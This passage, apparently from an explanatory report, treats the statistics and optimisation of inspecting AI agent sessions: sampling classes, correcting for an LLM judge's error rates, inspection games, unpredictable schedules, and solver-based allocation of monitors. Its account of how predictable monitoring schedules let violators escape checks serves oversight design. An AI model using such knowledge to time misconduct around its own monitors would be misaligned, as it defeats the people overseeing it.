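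They tested the design on six datasets with known labels, simulating each inspection hundreds of times. The table gives some of their results as efficiencies. An efficiency of 4 means the average squared error was a quarter of that of plain random sampling with the same number of labels.

| Dataset | Defect rate | Labels | Classes only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
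| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

The largest gains came where defects were rare, which is encouraging for agent monitoring. In the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, and adding classes corrected this. The combination was not always best, and on the handwritten digits an adaptive version of importance sampling that learned from early labels reached 10.31. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also searched over settings such as the power, so an operator choosing them without labels may gain less.

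Liu and colleagues had less success with importance sampling. They wanted to estimate a language model's accuracy on a set of questions while paying experts to mark only a few of its answers. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times and used its uncertainty as the score. When they adapted an existing importance-weighting method to this task, it failed to beat random sampling. The smaller model was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the larger one, and those questions received enormous weights.

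They got better results by using the same signal only to form classes. Their method groups the ten answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups (semantic entropy). Questions on which the small model always gave the same answer form one class, and the rest form four classes of equal size. The method then applies Neyman's rule, replacing σ with √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.75, where *p* is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.

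The added 0.75 acts as a generous floor on sampling rates. Because the square root never exceeds 0.5, no class gets a sampling rate more than about 1.7 times another's. With 70 expert-marked answers, this cautious version still lowered the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. Across four benchmarks, it needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision. On one benchmark, its error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's, compared with 82.8% for the ideal Neyman allocation, which uses the true standard deviations. Better guesses of σ would therefore have reduced the error only slightly.

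An agent operator's score will usually come from a separate model that knows less than the agent, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Using such a score to form a few classes with moderately different inspection rates is probably safer than giving every session its own probability. Their benchmarks also had answers that a program could compare, but two agent sessions can reach the same result by different steps, so measuring how well ten runs agree would be harder and far more expensive.

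### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge that misses defects makes the estimated rate too low, while false alarms make it too high. The probability *s* that the judge recognises a defect is called its *sensitivity*, and the probability that it passes a clean session is its *specificity*. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged rate is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false-alarm rate times the share of clean sessions. Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

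true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. Among 1,000 payments, it would flag on average 40 of the 50 defective ones and 28.5 of the 950 clean ones, for a flagged rate of 6.85%. The correction gives (0.0685 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0385/0.77, which is the true defect rate of 5%.

The same judge would flag 3.1% of lookup sessions, about 30 times the true defect rate, and nearly every flag would be a false alarm. The correction still works if the company knows the specificity exactly. If it uses 97% and the real figure is 97.2%, the corrected rate is −0.16%. If the real figure is 96.8%, the corrected rate is 0.36%. For a defect this rare, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the specificity matters more than any choice of sampling rates. The company also has to correct each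 class separately before weighting and adding the results.

### When the error rates are uncertain

An operator learns the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, sessions that both the judge and people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate when these figures are only estimates. With true rate θ, flagged rate *f*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*, it is approximately

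[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *t* − 1)²

where *n* is the number of sessions the judge reads, *m*₀ the number of clean sessions in the calibration set and *m*₁ the number of defective ones. If the judge reads 1,000 payments and people have labelled 100 clean and 100 defective payments, the estimate is 5% give or take 4.6 percentage points. Having the judge read more payments would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would still be 4.2 points, because the rest of the error comes from the calibration set.

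The company can get a smaller margin from the same 200 labels by labelling a larger share of clean sessions. When defects are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so clean sessions are more useful for calibration. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set, about ten sessions of each kind, and using it to choose the best mixture. For the payments, the best mixture is about eight clean sessions for every defective one. Labelling 180 clean and 20 defective payments would reduce the margin from 4.6 points to 3.9.

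A very small calibration set can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether language models recommend items that exist in a shop's or library's catalogue. For one film catalogue, it estimated the judge's specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper therefore kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

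The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags clean and defective sessions at the same rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) stresses that the variance grows as 1/*J*², so halving *J* doubles the standard error if nothing else changes.

*J* can also change when the operator replaces the model that the judge assesses. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when defects become more or less common, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. When Fiedler tested that condition on exam questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's biology answers and 0.38 for another's. Reusing a single calibration for two models could make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. A company that upgrades its agent therefore needs new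 calibration labels before it compares the old and new defect rates.

The correction formula fails when a quality gate never flags anything. Such a gate has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so *J* is 0 and the formula divides by zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used automatically generated conversations to test an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated quality gate flagged none, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects.

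The judge behind the gate had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted suspected bugs in 125, but its scoring form had no category for errors in the customer's basket or the order confirmation. It filed nearly all of these under "brand voice". The gate did not use the judge's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests. The company could have caught more defects by connecting the judge to the gate than by any statistical method.

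Some methods accept a little bias in exchange for more stable estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the defect rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. The estimated defect rate cannot fall below zero. The method had up to about 9% lower squared error than comparable ones, and a version that treats classes separately had up to about 30% lower error than the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. But the estimate is biased if the true error rates fall outside the plausible range.

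Another approach uses the judge only to support human reviewers. Kim (2026) proposes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that the judge rate everything and people rate a random sample drawn with known probabilities. The estimate starts from the judge's ratings and adjusts them by the weighted differences between the judge's and the human ratings. It remains valid even if the judge is poor, because the operator chose the sampling probabilities.

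The savings depend on *R*², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's verdicts predict. If *R*² is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings alone. That precision requires at least 60 human ratings, however many sessions the judge rates. Kim also recommends more human review in classes where the judge predicts human verdicts poorly.

When defects are rare, *R*² is low even if the judge is fairly good. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% has an *R*² of about 0.44 on the example's payments but only 0.02 on its lookups, where false alarms far outnumber real defects. So Kim's method would save the company up to 44% of its human reviews of payments, but almost none of its reviews of lookups if the company sampled lookups at a uniform rate.

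### People who adapt to inspection

So far we have assumed that inspections don't affect defect rates. That is reasonable when defects are the agent's own mistakes, but some come from people who use the agent to cheat. For example, a customer might learn how to talk the shop's agent into refunding a kettle that works. Once customers know which refunds the company checks, they can change what they ask for to avoid the checks.

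Game theorists study this situation as an *inspection game*. In the simplest version, a violation is worth *g* to the violator if nobody inspects it and costs *L* if somebody does. With inspection probability *y*, the violator expects to gain (1 − *y*)*g* − *yL*. This is negative, and the violation does not pay, only when

*y* > *g*/(*g* + *L*)

If the refund is worth $40 and being caught would cost the customer an account worth $160, the company has to inspect more than 20% of such refunds to make fraud unprofitable. If it inspected every class at the same rate of 8.5%, the customer would expect to gain about $23 from each attempt. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also accounts for the chance that an inspection misses the violation. With a judge that catches 80% of fraudulent refunds, the company has to inspect more than 25%.

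Someone with a throwaway account has almost nothing to lose, so *L* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. Sampling after the fact cannot deter them. The company must either stop the payment with an inline check or make the account worth keeping, for example by delaying refunds to new customers.

Deterrence can also conflict with catching the most defects per dollar. With the 1% floor, the company checks every payment but only 18% of file edits. If customers could get the same $40 by having the agent edit the price on an old order, and the judge caught every bad edit it checked, 18% would fall just short of the 20% needed to stop them. Fraud would move from payments to file edits, and the company would look in the wrong place if it relied on past defect rates. It would do better to raise the checking rate for those edits to 20% before the fraud appears.

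The only equilibrium in this game has both sides acting at random. If the company always inspected, nobody would cheat and the inspections would waste money. If it then stopped, people would cheat again. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that each side's probability depends only on the other's payoffs. The inspection rate settles at the violator's threshold, and the violation rate settles at the cost of an inspection divided by the value to the inspector of catching a violation. If a check costs $0.10 and catching a false refund is worth $40 to the company, 0.25% of refunds would be false. In this model, a harsher penalty reduces the number of inspections but doesn't change how much people cheat.

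An inspector can escape this result by committing to a rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period, against an opponent who can count them. If the inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the opponent obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The company could therefore announce that it checks a quarter of all refunds, provided that it keeps to that rate and nobody can tell which refunds it will check.

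### Why the sample has to be unpredictable

Deterrence depends on the probability of inspection at the moment of the violation. If the company checked every refund on Mondays and none on other days, it would inspect about 14% of refunds on average, but a customer who knew the schedule would face no chance of inspection from Tuesday to Sunday.

American air pollution monitoring has worked much like this. Under the federal Clean Air Act, some sites operate only once every three, six or 12 days, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure the air around sites with a six-day schedule on days when the monitors were off. The air was significantly worse on those days, especially when a city was at high risk of exceeding pollution limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate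 the reductions.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) later concluded that this kind of monitoring had led to underreported pollution. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), soot was about 9% higher when monitors with a three-day schedule were off. Measurements on monitored days may have been accurate, but they did not represent the other days. A predictable sample can therefore both weaken deterrence and bias the estimated defect rate, and inverse-probability weighting cannot remove the bias.

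A quota can be predictable too. Suppose the company can afford 2,000 checks of file edits and checks every edit from midnight until the budget runs out. If traffic is steady, the checks end at about 5:20 a.m., and anyone who notices can cheat safely for the rest of the day. In von Stengel's model, the opponent also violates freely after the last inspection. If the inspector has one inspection to use in six days, and the penalty equals the gain from a violation, the inspector should inspect with probability 1/7 on the first day. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/6 on the second day and 1/3 on the fifth, and the inspector uses it on the sixth. The opponent therefore can't be sure that any day is safe until the inspection has happened.

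The company can avoid this by deciding independently for each session whether to inspect it, using a secret random number drawn after the session has ended. It should not choose by a fixed feature such as the last digit of the account number, because a customer who escapes inspection once would always escape it. With independent draws at a rate of 18%, the number of file edits checked each day would typically differ from the average by about 37, which changes the daily bill by less than $2.

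## Solving the allocation exactly

With three classes and one kind of check, the company could find its best plan by ranking the classes by yield and funding them in that order until the budget ran out. This method can miss the best plan when there are dozens of classes, several kinds of monitor, and limits on reviewers' hours as well as money. A solver, a program that searches for the best plan within stated limits, can find it and prove that no other plan is better.

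### The plan as a linear program

A *linear program* maximises or minimises a weighted sum of quantities, within limits that are also weighted sums. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the numbers of lookups, file edits and payments that the company checks each day. If it wants to catch as many defects as possible while keeping a floor of 1% in every class, the program is:

maximise 0.001*a* + 0.01*b* + 0.05*c*

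subject to 0.02*a* + 0.05*b* + 0.10*c* ≤ 200

and 900 ≤ *a* ≤ 90,000, 90 ≤ *b* ≤ 9,000, 10 ≤ *c* ≤ 1,000

The weights in the first line are the defect rates, and those in the second are the costs of a check in dollars.

Solving this by hand gives the plan already found for a 1% floor. The company checks the minimum of 900 lookups and all 1,000 payments, uses the rest of its budget to check 1,640 file edits, and expects to find 67.3 defects.

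One more dollar would pay for inspecting 20 more file edits, which contain 0.2 defects on average. Economists call this the *shadow price* of the budget. At this rate, a larger budget pays for itself if catching a defect is worth more than $5. The shadow price is the same for any budget between $122.50 and $568. An extra dollar would go to inspecting payments below that range, finding 0.5 defects on average, and to inspecting lookups above it, finding 0.05.

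The shadow price also proves that the plan is optimal. To show this, we subtract 0.2 defects from the value of each check for every dollar it costs. A lookup then has a net value of 0.001 − 0.004 = −0.003 defects, a file edit has a net value of zero, and a payment has a net value of 0.03. Checking the minimum 900 lookups and all 1,000 payments gives the highest possible total, −2.7 + 30 = 27.3. Adding back the 40 defects subtracted for $200 of spending gives an upper limit of 67.3 for any plan, and the company's plan reaches it. The company gives up 2.7 defects a day to keep the minimum on lookups.

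### When choices come in whole numbers

The solution to a linear program may be 1,640.6 checks, but rounding down to 1,640 lowers the expected number of defects found by less than 0.01. Fractions cause trouble when the company has to decide whether to do something at all, such as building and testing a screen for a class, because half a screen is useless. A program in which some or all quantities must be whole numbers is an *integer program*.

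Suppose the company wants one rule for each class. It can inspect none of its sessions, screen every session at $0.001 each, or have the judge read every session at the usual cost. The screen flags 40% of defects. The judge, perfect in the example so far, now flags 90%.

| Class | Cost of screening all | Defects flagged | Cost of judging all | Defects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lookups | $90 | 36 | $1,800 | 81 |
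| B: file edits | $9 | 36 | $450 | 81 |
| C: payments | $1 | 20 | $100 | 45 |

Three options for each of three classes make 27 combinations. Judging all lookups or all file edits would alone exceed the budget, so 12 combinations remain. The best one screens lookups and file edits and judges class C. It costs $199 and flags 117 defects, compared with 67 under the linear program's plan, but these costs exclude following up flags and sorting out false alarms.

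Mathematicians call this a *multiple-choice knapsack problem*, after a hiker who must pack exactly one item from each group without overloading the bag. Unlike in the linear program, an extra dollar has no steady value. With $198, the company's best option is to screen all three classes for $100, which flags 92 defects and leaves $98 unspent. One more dollar lets it flag 25 more, so cutting a $200 budget by 1% would lose 21% of the flagged defects. Beyond $199, extra money doesn't increase the number flagged until the budget reaches $541, when the company could judge file edits and screen the other two classes, flagging 137.

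### Dynamic programming

Checking every combination is easy with three classes, but 20 classes would have 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. *Dynamic programming* avoids most of this work by adding one class at a time and recording the best result for every possible budget. For each budget, it compares the options for the new class, adding the defects that each would flag to the best result already recorded for the money left over:

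best with *k* classes and budget *x* = the largest value of (defects flagged in class *k*) + (best with *k* − 1 classes and budget *x* − cost)

In the example, the company can start with payments. With no money, it flags nothing. With $1 to $99, it can screen them and flag 20 defects, and with $100 or more, it can judge them and flag 45.

The company next adds file edits. With $109, it could skip them and flag 45 defects in payments, or spend $9 on screening them and have $100 left for payments. Screening file edits flags 36 defects, and the first table lists 45 for the remaining $100, which makes 36 + 45 = 81. The company records 81 as the best result for $109 and repeats the comparison for every other whole-dollar budget up to $200.

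Finally, the company adds lookups. If it leaves them uninspected, it still has $200 for the other actions, which gives 81. Screening them costs $90 and adds 36. The remaining $110 is also worth 81 in the second table, for a total of 117. The company then works backwards to recover the plan, which is to screen lookups and file edits, leaving $101 to judge payments.

With 20 classes, 201 budgets from $0 to $200 and three options, this takes 20 × 201 × 3 = 12,060 updates. The finished table also gives the best result for every smaller budget, so the manager would see the drop at $198. Counting in cents would require about 1.2 million updates, still very little for a computer. If the company counts in dollars, it should round each cost up so that the plan cannot overspend.

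The method works because the best way to spend the remaining money doesn't depend on how the company spent the rest. This isn't true if two classes share a screen, because screening one then makes it cheaper to screen the other. The company could then treat the two as a single class with more options.

Manufacturers have used this approach for decades. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) credits Lindsay and Bishop with formulating the problem of where to place inspections along a production line as a dynamic program in 1964. Their program minimised the cost of inspection plus the penalties for defects that got through.

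### Branch and bound

Dynamic programming becomes unwieldy with several budgets, because the table needs an entry for every combination of money, reviewer hours and computing time. General-purpose solvers use *branch and bound*. They first allow fractions and solve the resulting linear program. Since removing a restriction can't make the best plan worse, the answer is an upper bound on what any whole-number plan can achieve.

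If the company has only $150, it still can't afford to judge all lookups or all file edits, so the solver drops those options. With fractions allowed, the best plan is to screen A and B, judge about half of the payments and screen the rest, which flags 104.6 defects.

The solver then branches on what the company does with payments. If the company doesn't inspect them, it can flag at most 72 defects in the other classes. If it screens them, it can screen the other classes too and flag 92 defects for $100. If it judges them, it has $50 left, enough to screen all file edits and 46% of lookups, which gives a bound of 97.4 defects.

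Screening everything is a whole-number plan with a value of 92, so the solver keeps it as the best so far and discards the branch that cannot exceed 72. The branch that judges payments might still contain a better plan, so the solver divides it again. Screening lookups as well would cost at least $190, and leaving them uninspected would give at most 81. Neither option can beat 92, so screening everything is optimal.

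If the solver had stopped before that last division, it would have had a plan worth 92 and a bound of 97.4. It would have reported an *optimality gap* of (97.4 − 92)/92, or 5.9%, meaning that no plan could be more than 5.9% better. The plan was already optimal, but the solver had not yet proved it. On large problems the proof can take most of the running time, so an operator may reasonably stop at a gap of 1%.

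Branch and bound can also be very slow. Integer programming is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. But many practical cases are easy, and a company with 20 classes is unlikely to have difficulty.

### Placing monitors in a computer network

Network engineers have studied a harder version of the problem, in which monitors overlap. In *Locating network monitors*, Suh, Guo and colleagues (2004) considered where to install devices that record passing traffic. Each flow follows one route, so a monitor on any link along the route can record all of it, and a second monitor on the same route adds nothing. The value of a monitor therefore depends on where the others are. An agent operator has a similar problem if sessions pass through shared gateways to files, payments and the web.

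Suh and colleagues wrote an integer program to cover as much traffic as possible within a budget. It has a yes-or-no variable for each link, which records whether the link has a monitor, and another for each flow, which can be "yes" only if some link on its route has one. They proved that this problem and several variants are NP-hard, and proposed a greedy rule that repeatedly adds the monitor that covers the most new traffic per dollar.

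On a network of 10 routers and 14 links, the greedy rule came close to the optimum, and four monitors recorded more than 90% of packets. On a network with 27 nodes, the researchers could compute exact solutions for at most five monitors. The greedy choice of three monitors on that network matched the optimum and covered about 90% of packets. The researchers generated the traffic artificially and gave every monitor the same cost, so the test was easier than many real cases. They also suspected that a few busy links carried most of the traffic, which would help a greedy rule.

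When monitors could sample, Suh and colleagues solved the problem in two stages. They chose the locations with the greedy rule, then set the sampling rates with a standard method for smooth problems. These rates were the best for the chosen locations, but other locations might have allowed better rates. On the 10-router network, the result was again close to the optimum.

Traffic also varies, and a plan that fits the budget on an average day may exceed it on a busy one. Esmaeilian (2024), in *Proactive Traffic Sampling with Dynamic Flow Rates in Software-Defined Networks*, addresses this with a system called dSamp. Its integer program assigns each flow to at most one switch for sampling and maximises the number of flows sampled at their full target rate. It also requires that the chance of overloading any switch stay below a chosen level. If a switch's load is roughly normally distributed,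 this means that

average load + *z* × standard deviation of the load ≤ capacity

where *z* is 1.64 for a 5% chance of overload.

A small example in the thesis shows why variation matters. Two switches share two steady flows and two erratic ones. Giving each switch one of each kind balances the average load, but leaves each switch with a 14% chance of overload. Putting both erratic flows on one switch and both steady ones on the other reduces each switch's chance to 8%.

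The standard deviation contains a square root, so the program is no longer linear, and Esmaeilian found that it took too long to solve even for small networks. A linear version worked only for small networks, but an approximate version handled large ones and outperformed two earlier methods by up to 10% in simulations.

The example company should also allow for variation, because its $199 plan leaves only $1 to spare. If the daily number of payments has a standard deviation of 100, the cost of judging them has a standard deviation of $10, and the company would exceed $200 on about 46% of days. To keep that below 5%, it would need a budget of about $215. If $200 is a hard limit, it would have to screen all three classes instead and flag 92 defects.

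### Greedy rules and multi-agent systems

A greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value if three conditions hold. Adding a monitor must never reduce the total value. Each monitor must add no more value to a large set of monitors than to a smaller set within it, a property called *submodularity*. Every monitor must also use the same amount of the budget.

To prove this, suppose the best plan uses *k* monitors. At any step of the greedy rule, adding all *k* of them would close the remaining gap to the best plan, so at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of it. The rule adds a monitor at least as good as that one, so each step also closes at least 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best plan's value, a fraction less than 1/*e*, or about 37%.

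A rule that buys the most defects per dollar can choose badly when monitors differ in cost. Suppose the budget is $200, and one monitor costs $1 and finds two defects while another costs $200 and finds 200. The rule buys the $1 monitor first and can't afford the other, so it finds two defects instead of 200. To restore the guarantee, the operator has to run the rule from every affordable starting set of up to three monitors and keep the best result.

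Submodularity can also fail when monitors are useful only together. In the kettle session, the wrong account is detectable only by comparing the refund call with the order lookup. Monitoring either one alone adds no value, so a greedy rule might never choose the pair.

*How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) applies the guarantee to groups of agents that influence one another. The operator decides where to place a few expensive "correctors", which pull a large group of cheap, unreliable agents towards the truth. Itkin proves that the reduction in average error is submodular even when correctors differ in strength. The proof does not cover changes to the links between agents, or the worst-case error. The guarantee applies only to the value obtained from a fixed budget, so an operator with a fixed quality target may have to spend considerably more than the minimum.

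In one experiment, 25 small language models repeatedly copied the majority opinion of their neighbours, with six of them fixed on a false answer. About 1.7 correctors in the best-connected positions gave the true answer an even chance of winning, compared with seven in random positions. But when the agents had full evidence of their own, the advantage of good placement disappeared. Placement should therefore matter most where agents pass on one another's claims without checking them. The experiment tested a simple preference for well-connected agents, so it supports careful placement more than it supports the 63% guarantee.

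Itkin also measured how well models of different sizes could choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one when given the evidence. Accuracy levelled off at about two billion parameters, which favours buying many medium-sized correctors. On a task that required tracing what a program would print, small models did no better than chance, and accuracy rose steadily with size among larger ones. A company could include the choice of model size in its knapsack problem by giving each class separate options for a small judge and a large one.

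*AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which steps to observe within a multi-agent session. It borrows a model from manufacturing in which an error enters at one stage and spreads to later ones. The method learns from error-free sessions how each stage normally affects the next, then looks for a limited number of stages whose outputs best reveal where an error began. The score it maximises (the logarithm of a determinant) rises when an observation adds new information and hardly changes when the observation repeats information from the others. This score is submodular, so the greedy guarantee would apply, although the paper doesn't specify how the method searches for the best set.

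On Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs others that browse the web and write code, AgentSoV located errors as accurately when it observed 10% of stages as when it observed all of them. A simpler tool-calling system needed broader coverage. Even when AgentSoV observed every stage, it identified the faulty step in only 39% of failed Magentic-One sessions, and there were only 54 such sessions. These sessions were also already known to have failed, and locating the error in a failed session is easier than finding the failed sessions among thousands of good ones.

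In a third system, hiding the outputs of two of the five agents made AgentSoV more accurate, because those outputs obscured the signs of the error. The mathematical score never falls when the operator adds an observation, so a solver would not have predicted this. An operator should test a monitoring plan on sessions with known errors before relying on its score.

### Spacing checks along a long session

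Monitoring a long session also involves deciding how often to check it. Emadi studies a process in which the operator sees every step but learns only at the end whether the result was good, and wants to find out which step tends to cause failures. Each later step blurs the evidence. If the signal shrinks by a factor η at every step, and Δ² measures its initial strength, then finding out whether a step *d* steps before the next check is faulty takes at least about

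1 / (η^*d* Δ²)

sessions. Suppose a session has 200 steps, η is 0.9 and Δ² is 0.2. With a check only at the end, the operator would need at least seven billion sessions to learn about the first step. Two checks along the way would reduce the minimum to about 5,800, and three to about 970.

If the signal shrinks at the same rate throughout, evenly spaced checks are best, because the step furthest from its next check determines how many sessions the operator needs. In a simulated 20-step process with three intermediate checks, spacing them evenly gave a worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than placing them early, late or at random.

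Emadi shows that a greedy rule needs the fewest checks when some steps blur the evidence more than others. Working forward from the start of a session, the operator places each check as late as possible without losing more of the signal than the available number of sessions can make up for. This works because delaying a check as long as possible never makes the rest of the session harder to cover. An agent that summarises its earlier work may lose much of the evidence in one step, so the rule would put checks closer together around summaries. OpenAI already checks its internal coding agents at those points.

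The calculation depends on η, which nobody seems to have measured for deployed agents. The calculation also matters less if a judge can recognise the faulty step by reading a finished trace, because the operator then has the information that the final outcome doesn't provide.

### When the assumed defect rates are wrong

A solver finds the best plan for the numbers it receives, so an optimality gap of zero doesn't show that those numbers are right. Suppose the company reruns its linear program assuming that 2.5% of payments are defective, half the true rate. Payments would seem to yield 0.25 defects per dollar, still more than the 0.2 for file edits, so the plan would stay the same. The company would expect to find 42 defects a day but would find 67.

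If the company assumes a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true one, payment checks seem to yield only 0.05 defects per dollar. The solver then cuts payment checks to the floor of 10 and allocates 3,620 checks to file edits. The company finds about 38 defects a day instead of 67, a loss of 44%. The solver still reports that the plan is optimal, and the total looks reassuring because it is close to the 37 or so the company expected.

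The plan changes only when the assumed rate for payments falls below 2%, the rate at which their yield equals that of file edits. Under the knapsack plan, which is less sensitive, the company would still judge payments at an assumed rate of 0.5%, because it has no other way to use the $99. An operator can find such thresholds by solving the problem again with different rates, then focus on measuring the rates that could change the plan.

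The floor on payments would eventually reveal the mistake. At 10 checks a day, the company would expect to find one bad payment every 20 days but would find one about every two days.

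## Searching for an allocation at random and learning it from results

An exact solver needs a formula for the number of defects each plan would find. A company without such a formula can try out plans and keep the best, and most methods for doing this use randomness.

Searching for a plan at random is separate from picking sessions at random. A random sample of sessions lets the company estimate how many defects it missed. A random search looks for a good plan, which may itself involve no chance, such as "judge every payment". An exact solver may produce a plan to check 1,640 file edits, but the company still has to draw those edits at random.

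### Random search

The simplest search generates plans at random, discards those that exceed the budget and keeps the one with the highest score. It does badly on the small problem solved earlier with dynamic programming, which has three options for each of three classes. Each draw has a 1 in 27 chance of producing the best plan, so the chance of missing it in *k* draws is (26/27)^*k*, which falls below 5% only after 80 draws. Checking every combination means trying just 27 plans, because none is repeated.

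Random search is more useful when there are too many plans to check them all. With 59 draws, it has a 95% chance of finding a plan in the best 5%, whether there are a thousand plans or 3.5 billion. It needs 299 draws for the same chance of finding one in the best 1%. But a plan in the best 1% may still be far from optimal, since 1% of 3.5 billion is 35 million plans.

### Simulated annealing and evolutionary search

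*Simulated annealing* starts with one plan and changes it a little at a time. At each step, the program changes the option for one class at random and scores the result. It keeps every improvement. If the new plan scores lower by an amount Δ, the program still accepts it with probability

e^(−Δ/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, starts high and gradually falls. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets a metal settle into a more regular structure.

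Accepting a worse plan can help the program reach a better one. Suppose the company has $150 and its current plan screens file edits and judges payments, which costs $109 and flags 81 defects. Changing the option for any one class either exceeds the budget or flags fewer defects, so a program that accepted only improvements would stop here. The best plan screens all three classes and flags 92. To reach it, the program must first replace the judge with the screen for payments, which lowers the score by 25, and then start screening lookups. At a temperature of 20, it accepts the lower score with probability e^(−1.25), or 29%. At a temperature of 5, the probability is 0.7%. The program therefore explores widely at first and settles on a good plan as the temperature falls. Cooling slowly enough guarantees that it will eventually settle on the best plan, but this takes too long to be practical.

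*Evolutionary search* works with many plans at once. In each round, the program discards the plans with the lowest scores and replaces them with combinations of surviving pairs, occasionally making a random change. With a $200 budget, one plan might screen lookups and file edits, flagging 72 defects for $99. Another might judge only payments, flagging 45 defects for $100. Combining them produces the best plan, which flags 117 defects for $199. If the budget were $150, the same combination would exceed it, and the program would have to discard or repair the plan.

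Combining plans works well here because each class adds separately to the total. Dynamic programming relies on the same property and always finds the best plan, so the company has no reason to use evolutionary search on this problem.

### When a search is worth running

Search is useful when the only way to score a plan is to replay recorded traffic. Suppose the company wants to choose, for each class, how suspicious a session must look before the screen flags it and what share of flagged sessions the judge reads. All three classes share the judge, so flagging more lookups can delay checks on payments. A formula for the result would be hard to write, but a program can run any plan on last week's sessions and count the defects that plan would have found.

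Six settings with ten possible values each make a million plans. If one replay takes a minute, scoring them all would take nearly two years, while scoring 299 random plans would take five hours. Simulated annealing or evolutionary search may find a better plan than random search in the same time if similar plans have similar scores. Otherwise, neither method has much advantage.

The company can use a replay to score a plan only if it knows which recorded sessions were defective. If it judged only payments last week, it cannot tell what a plan with more lookup checks would have found. It needs verdicts on a random sample from every class, weighted to account for the sampling probabilities. Even then, a replay cannot show how customers or agents would have reacted to a different plan.

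Search can also help when checks interact. In the kettle session, for example, the checks on the order lookup and the refund call are useful only together. Simulated annealing can accept one without losing any defects and add the other later. An exact solver can handle a few such pairs if someone lists them, so search is most useful when there are too many interactions to list or they are poorly understood.

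At the other extreme, a greedy rule finds the best division when each item's value depends only on its own share of the budget and each extra unit adds no more than the last. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) uses such a rule to divide a language model's repeated attempts among problems. If each attempt solves a problem with probability *p*, the next attempt after *k* earlier ones adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*k* to the expected number solved, so the rule always gives the next attempt to the problem where it adds the most. An operator could divide a judge's repeated readings among sessions in the same way if the judge's mistakes were independent from one reading to the next. They often won't be, because a judge that misunderstands a session once is likely to misunderstand it again.

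### Why the winning plan looks better than it is

The highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how well that plan will do, which decision analysts call the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose the company tries 100 plans that would each find 67 defects a day on average, and scores each plan on a different day. The number found varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 8. The highest of the 100 scores would be about 87, so the company would expect that plan to find 87 defects a day, but it would find 67 on average. With 1,000 plans, the highest score would be about 93.

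If some plans really are better than others, searching still helps, but less than the scores suggest. Suppose the plans' true averages have a standard deviation of 4. The top-scoring plan of 100 would score about 90 but then average about 72 defects a day.

Bae (2026), in *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, measured this kind of bias in an audit of routing solvers rather than agent traffic. The solvers are neural networks that generate many routes through 100 stops and keep the shortest. Bae asked whether the solvers would find shorter routes if some problems received more attempts and others fewer, with the total unchanged.

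The three solvers appeared to gain 2.2% to 2.6% when Bae chose the division and scored it on the same stored routes, but the gain almost disappeared when he chose it on half the routes and scored it on the other half. In the original version, from August 2026, Bae concluded that there was no detectable gain on the kind of problems the solvers had been trained for.

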